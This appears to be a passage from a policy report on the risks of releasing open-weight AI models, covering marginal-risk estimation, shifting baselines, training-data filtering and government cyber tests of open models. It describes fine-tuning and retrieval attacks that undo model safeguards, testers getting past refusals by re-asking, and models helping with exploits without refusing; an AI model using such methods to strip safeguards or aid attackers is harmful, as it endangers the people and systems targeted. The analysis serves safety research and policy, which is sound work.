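OpenAI's second conclusion is about *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it, to be repeated for each kind of misuse:

1. describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have
2. establish how much of this harm already happens without open models
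3. list the existing defences
4. look for evidence that open models add to the harm
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models existed, and spam filters can catch these emails whether a person or a model wrote them. An open model might therefore add less harm than its fluent writing suggests. People could also already make fake sexual images of real people with Photoshop, but an open image model fine-tuned on one person's photographs lets people without any skill make them, and some of these models run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable for such images but low for finding software flaws automatically. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered some of the steps.

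The conclusion about software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. These were reasonable in early 2024, but by 2026 the best closed models were breaking into simulated company networks. Marginal risk estimates therefore need to be dated, like any other test result.

Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that the six steps can settle whether to release a model. The steps don't include weighing the benefits of openness, and they can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The framework also lets an assessor choose the baseline for an open release, such as the world as it is or a release of the same model through an API. The API comparison must account for how well the API's safeguards work, since users can jailbreak closed models too.

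### The ratchet

The choice of baseline causes a problem when many developers release models one after another. Suppose experts consider a score of 70 on some test dangerous, and the best open model scores 40. Each developer releases a model only if it scores at most three points above the best open model so far. After ten releases, each gaining the full three points, the best open model scores 70. At one release every two months, this takes 20 months. If five companies each make two of the releases, each has added only six points and can truthfully say that none of its releases made much difference.

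Ziosi and colleagues report that this problem has been compared to a boiling frog, and add that AI companies have no shared baseline. OpenAI's study shows how a baseline can move during a single assessment. The company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally beat. Partway through, other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. gpt-oss then no longer stood out, so its marginal risk had fallen even though the model was as dangerous as before.

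Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release adds, given everyone else's releases. If an equally capable model is already available to everyone, withholding another one prevents little harm, and a developer can reasonably take that into account. But marginal risk works badly as a rule for all developers to follow, because each release lowers the marginal risk of the next.

One remedy is to set an absolute limit as well. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk for this reason. OpenAI's High threshold could serve as such a limit, though a company can easily move a limit that outsiders can't see. Another remedy is to fix the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with the open models of January 2025, or with what people could do using only a search engine. In the example above, the first release would then count as three points and the tenth as 30. Companies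 would also have to use the same baseline, since otherwise each could pick the date that suited it.

A fixed baseline shows the total, but the tenth developer can't fix the problem by stopping alone, because people can still download the ninth model. Someone who can influence all the developers has to respond, either by restricting further releases or by paying for better defences. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that government bodies have recognised restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no clear mechanism for escalating to it.

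Tse and colleagues propose "yellow lines", set below the "red lines" that mark unacceptable outcomes, to give early warning. They argue that the capability levels that trigger action should be lower for open models, because open developers lack the access controls that let closed developers compensate for some errors of judgement. They note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open models. Until someone does, developers should report how much each model differs from both the current best open model and a baseline from a fixed date. The first comparison helps developers decide about a single release, and the second shows the cumulative effect of releases.

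### Safeguards meant to survive in the weights

A developer could avoid some of these difficulties if its published model stayed safe after tampering. Fine-tuning quickly undoes safeguards added after training, so *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering the training data instead.

Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. A simple program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which were fewer than 10% of the total. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text, much of it presumably harmless. In a milder version, they used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents for the last phase of training and kept many of them.

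The filtered models performed much worse than an unfiltered model on the removed topics and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after their initial training. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the other models' safeguards.

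The protection is still modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost around $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data would be a greater obstacle than the computation, because the benchmark whose documents they used cost over $200,000 to create and really dangerous material might need more expertise. That is a good point, but an attacker might be able to get some of the data from another, unfiltered open model.

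Search is a more basic limit, since a filtered model can use a supplied passage about as well as an unfiltered one can. The researchers reduced this problem by adding *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence they tried. They argue that the model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where much of the model's value would lie in finding, combining and explaining many passages.

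The team also tried teaching the model false information about the dangerous topics, but this worked no better than filtering and often increased its scores. Measuring what a model knows was also difficult. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone.

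Filtering training data has to be thorough to work, because halving the number of documents about a fact still leaves a model plenty to learn it from. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did no worse in biology than OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way.

Two studies from late 2026 extend the approach. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the training text and also trained the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted material, alternating this with normal training. In a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge as with filtering alone. This figure can't be multiplied by the resistance in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models, subjects and measures differ. It is still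 a large improvement, and the trade-off with the model's other knowledge became more favourable as the models grew. However, *DETER* used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and a billion parameters is about a thousandth the size of the largest open models.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at handling such proteins, without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in the larger models, which is encouraging because those would otherwise be the most useful for misuse.

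Developers can therefore make some kinds of knowledge harder to restore, but they can't yet assume a filtered model will never regain it. A release assessment should test the filter against fine-tuning and search together, because an attacker can combine them.

### What institutes found in the models of 2026

OpenAI's study suggests a standard for other open releases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model must analyse its potential harms under malicious fine-tuning. The government institutes' published tests of leading models have been more limited.

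AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks. On AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did much worse on the simulated attack.

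The safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. Price wasn't much of a barrier either. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts only help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but they are a reason to compare models at equal cost as well as over equal numbers of attempts.

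AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a record for open models in offensive security. It was still well behind the leading American models and couldn't complete the hardest levels of exploit development. It helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

Weak refusals matter less here than they would in a closed model, since people can remove them from open weights anyway. A bigger limitation is that AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full capabilities, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A team like OpenAI's, with a large budget for fine-tuning, might have found greater capabilities.

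Such tests can achieve more before the weights are published. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 after Moonshot had published the weights, when even an alarming result couldn't have stopped the release. Z.AI decided to let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publication, which is a better approach if the partners' findings can delay the release.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provides a second set of estimates of the gap. It has a general index, which combines many benchmarks, and an index for cybersecurity.

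| Source | Measure | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short security tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated corporate network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | General index, earlier estimate | Best open models | 3 |
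| Epoch AI | General index, since January 2026 | Best open models | 4 |

AISI's figures suggest that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's October figure doesn't show it narrowing further, but the two organisations use different tests, so the trend is uncertain. Both compare models as released, but an attacker can fine-tune an open model, which could make the gap smaller in practice than in the table.

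### What a short lag does to the case for withholding

Withholding weights can still be right when others will soon release something similar, although people often treat a short lag as a reason to publish. Suppose that, compared with hosting the same model, open weights would cause h dollars of extra harm and bring b dollars of extra benefit each month. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in L months, withholding is worth L × (h − b). A smaller L brings this closer to zero but doesn't change its sign, so withholding is still right if h is greater than b.

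The formula also treats every month as equally dangerous, but the danger probably varies. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. On this view, the first months after a new capability appears are the most dangerous, and withholding the weights covers them. This argument applies much more to software flaws than to engineered viruses.

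If a company that already publishes its models withheld one, it would delay open access to that model's abilities only until another open model caught up, so the lag behind closed models is the wrong measure of that delay. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, and by mid-October GLM-5.3 was top of Epoch's cybersecurity ranking for open models. By itself, Moonshot could perhaps have delayed open access to such abilities by less than three months. If Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek all withheld their models, the delay could be much longer. The lag behind closed models depends on what a few companies decide, so it is a mistake to treat it as fixed when arguing about what those companies should do.

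The lag can also help with planning. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. But a hospital deciding when to replace an old system would be unwise to assume it has more time than that.

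The developer of that open model would have one advantage over OpenAI, because it could see what people had done with Astra in the meantime. A few months without serious misuse would be weak evidence that the capability is less dangerous than the tests suggested, because the public has only used Astra with refusals, monitoring and account bans in place.
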